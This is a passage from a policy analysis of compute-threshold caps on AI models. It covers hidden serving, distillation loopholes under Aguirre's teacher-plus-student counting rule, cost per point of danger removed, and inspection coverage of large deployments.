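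Serving is easier to hide than training because a provider can split it among many sites. At half a byte for each of its 3 trillion parameters, one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in the memory of about 20 H100s, far too few for a satellite to find. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP banned this model, anyone who had already downloaded it could keep running it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to enforce because few companies have copies of the closed models above it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to stop models from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

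Hidden chips matter less for a universal percentage cut. If a million of the 20.2 million chips escaped a 20 percent cut, total use would still fall by 19 percent. Hidden commercial services would also struggle to grow, since customers have to be able to find them.

### Small models with large teachers

Developers can also stay within the law and still offer something close to a banned model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation can match a model's abilities with as little as a tenth of the training compute. Heavier inference can also give exempt systems abilities near the frontier, though it makes each request more expensive.

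Aguirre's definition in *Keep the Future Human* closes much of the distillation gap by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, this takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a 10^26 line. A larger model, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has 200 billion parameters, wrote one trillion of those tokens. Writing them took another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under Aguirre's rule the small model's total is

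3 × 10^26 + 2.4 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^23 = about 3.03 × 10^26 FLOP

The small model is now at three times the threshold, although its own training is less than 1 percent of the total. Serving it would be illegal even if customers used it only to copy figures from invoices.

The rule can ban a student model even if all its teacher models are legal. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, a company could serve two models that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP each, but not a small model that learned from both, because its total would be above 1.2 × 10^27. The definition also covers AI-written training text and treats uncertain cases as connected, so a developer that trained on web pages might have to prove that no chatbot wrote them.

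Extending a frontier-only cap to models trained using a flagship could greatly widen it. If companies used their flagships to train their cheaper closed models, a flagship ban would become a ban on nearly all closed models. By the earlier estimates, that would raise the yearly cost from between $7 billion and $27 billion to between $16 billion and $59 billion. The cost could be higher still, because the higher range assumes that users can switch to open-weight models, and the rule would ban any open-weight models trained using a flagship. Inspectors would also need training records from every exempt developer, since a model's answers don't reliably show whether a flagship was used to train it.

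Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two narrower fixes. One would cover a student model whenever its teacher was above the line, even if the company never released the teacher. This would catch the small model in the first example but not the one with two legal teachers. The other would lower the line tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25. The small model in the first example would still be legal, so this fix would cost users less but leave more of the gap open.

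### Cost at equal effectiveness

A frontier ban costs less when the permitted models are better, but it may also achieve less. Suppose that, in the invented market, users who switch to permitted models keep the same share of dangerous abilities as of useful ones. If they keep 60 percent of the value of frontier work, the ban removes 40 percent of the danger. If they keep 90 percent, it removes 10 percent. In both cases, the ban costs 5 for each percentage point of danger removed.

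The next table assumes that the danger comes only from frontier work and that users can't switch models under the universal cap.

| Policy | Loss | Danger removed | Loss per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier ban, 60% retained | 200 | 40% | 5 |
| Frontier ban, 90% retained | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Universal cut of 20%, priced | 20 | None | – |
| Universal cut of 20%, proportional | 128 | 20% | 6.4 |
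| Universal cut of 70%, priced | 340 | 40% | 8.5 |

The 20 percent cut made through prices removes no danger because it stops only bulk work. To remove 40 percent of the danger through prices, the government would first have to price out all bulk and ordinary work.

The rough market figures give a similar result. A flagship ban costs about $0.6 billion a year for each percentage point of danger removed, in both the low and the high case, compared with about $1.2 billion for a proportional universal cut. Monitoring could make the ban the more expensive option if the ban achieves little. If users keep 89 percent of the value and exempt hosts run standard software, the ban and the monitoring slowdown together cost $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion per point. With well-configured software, monitoring adds less than $0.1 billion per point.

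However, the switch may not reduce danger and usefulness equally. Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than on general tests, which suggests that a frontier ban would remove more hacking ability than everyday usefulness, and so would prevent more harm for its cost than these figures imply. Heavier inference could have the opposite effect. A business with millions of routine requests can't afford to spend 100 times as much on each one, but a criminal with a single valuable target might. Ordinary users would then bear the full cost of the ban, while the people it was meant to stop would avoid much of its effect.

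### Covering only the largest deployments

Supporters of a cap can reply that it does not have to reach everyone. If the danger comes from millions of AI agents working at once, or from very large computations on a single problem, a few hundred hidden chips hardly matter. Even a site with 10,000 chips holds only 0.05 percent of the world total. Inspecting only sites of that size or larger would cut visits by a factor of at least 7 and spare most small hosts the cost of proving what they run.

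Harack and colleagues consider a perfect inspection system that covers 80 percent of a country's computing hardware. They say that whether the remaining 20 percent is acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose. Partial coverage would be much less effective against someone who needs only one copy of a dangerous model.

A limit based on the size of each site would also encourage large companies to divide their chips among many small sites, which is easy to do for serving. A better rule would count all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. Investigators have traced 78 percent of frontier AI chips to their owners, so the largest providers would struggle to avoid this rule, at least in countries that cooperate.
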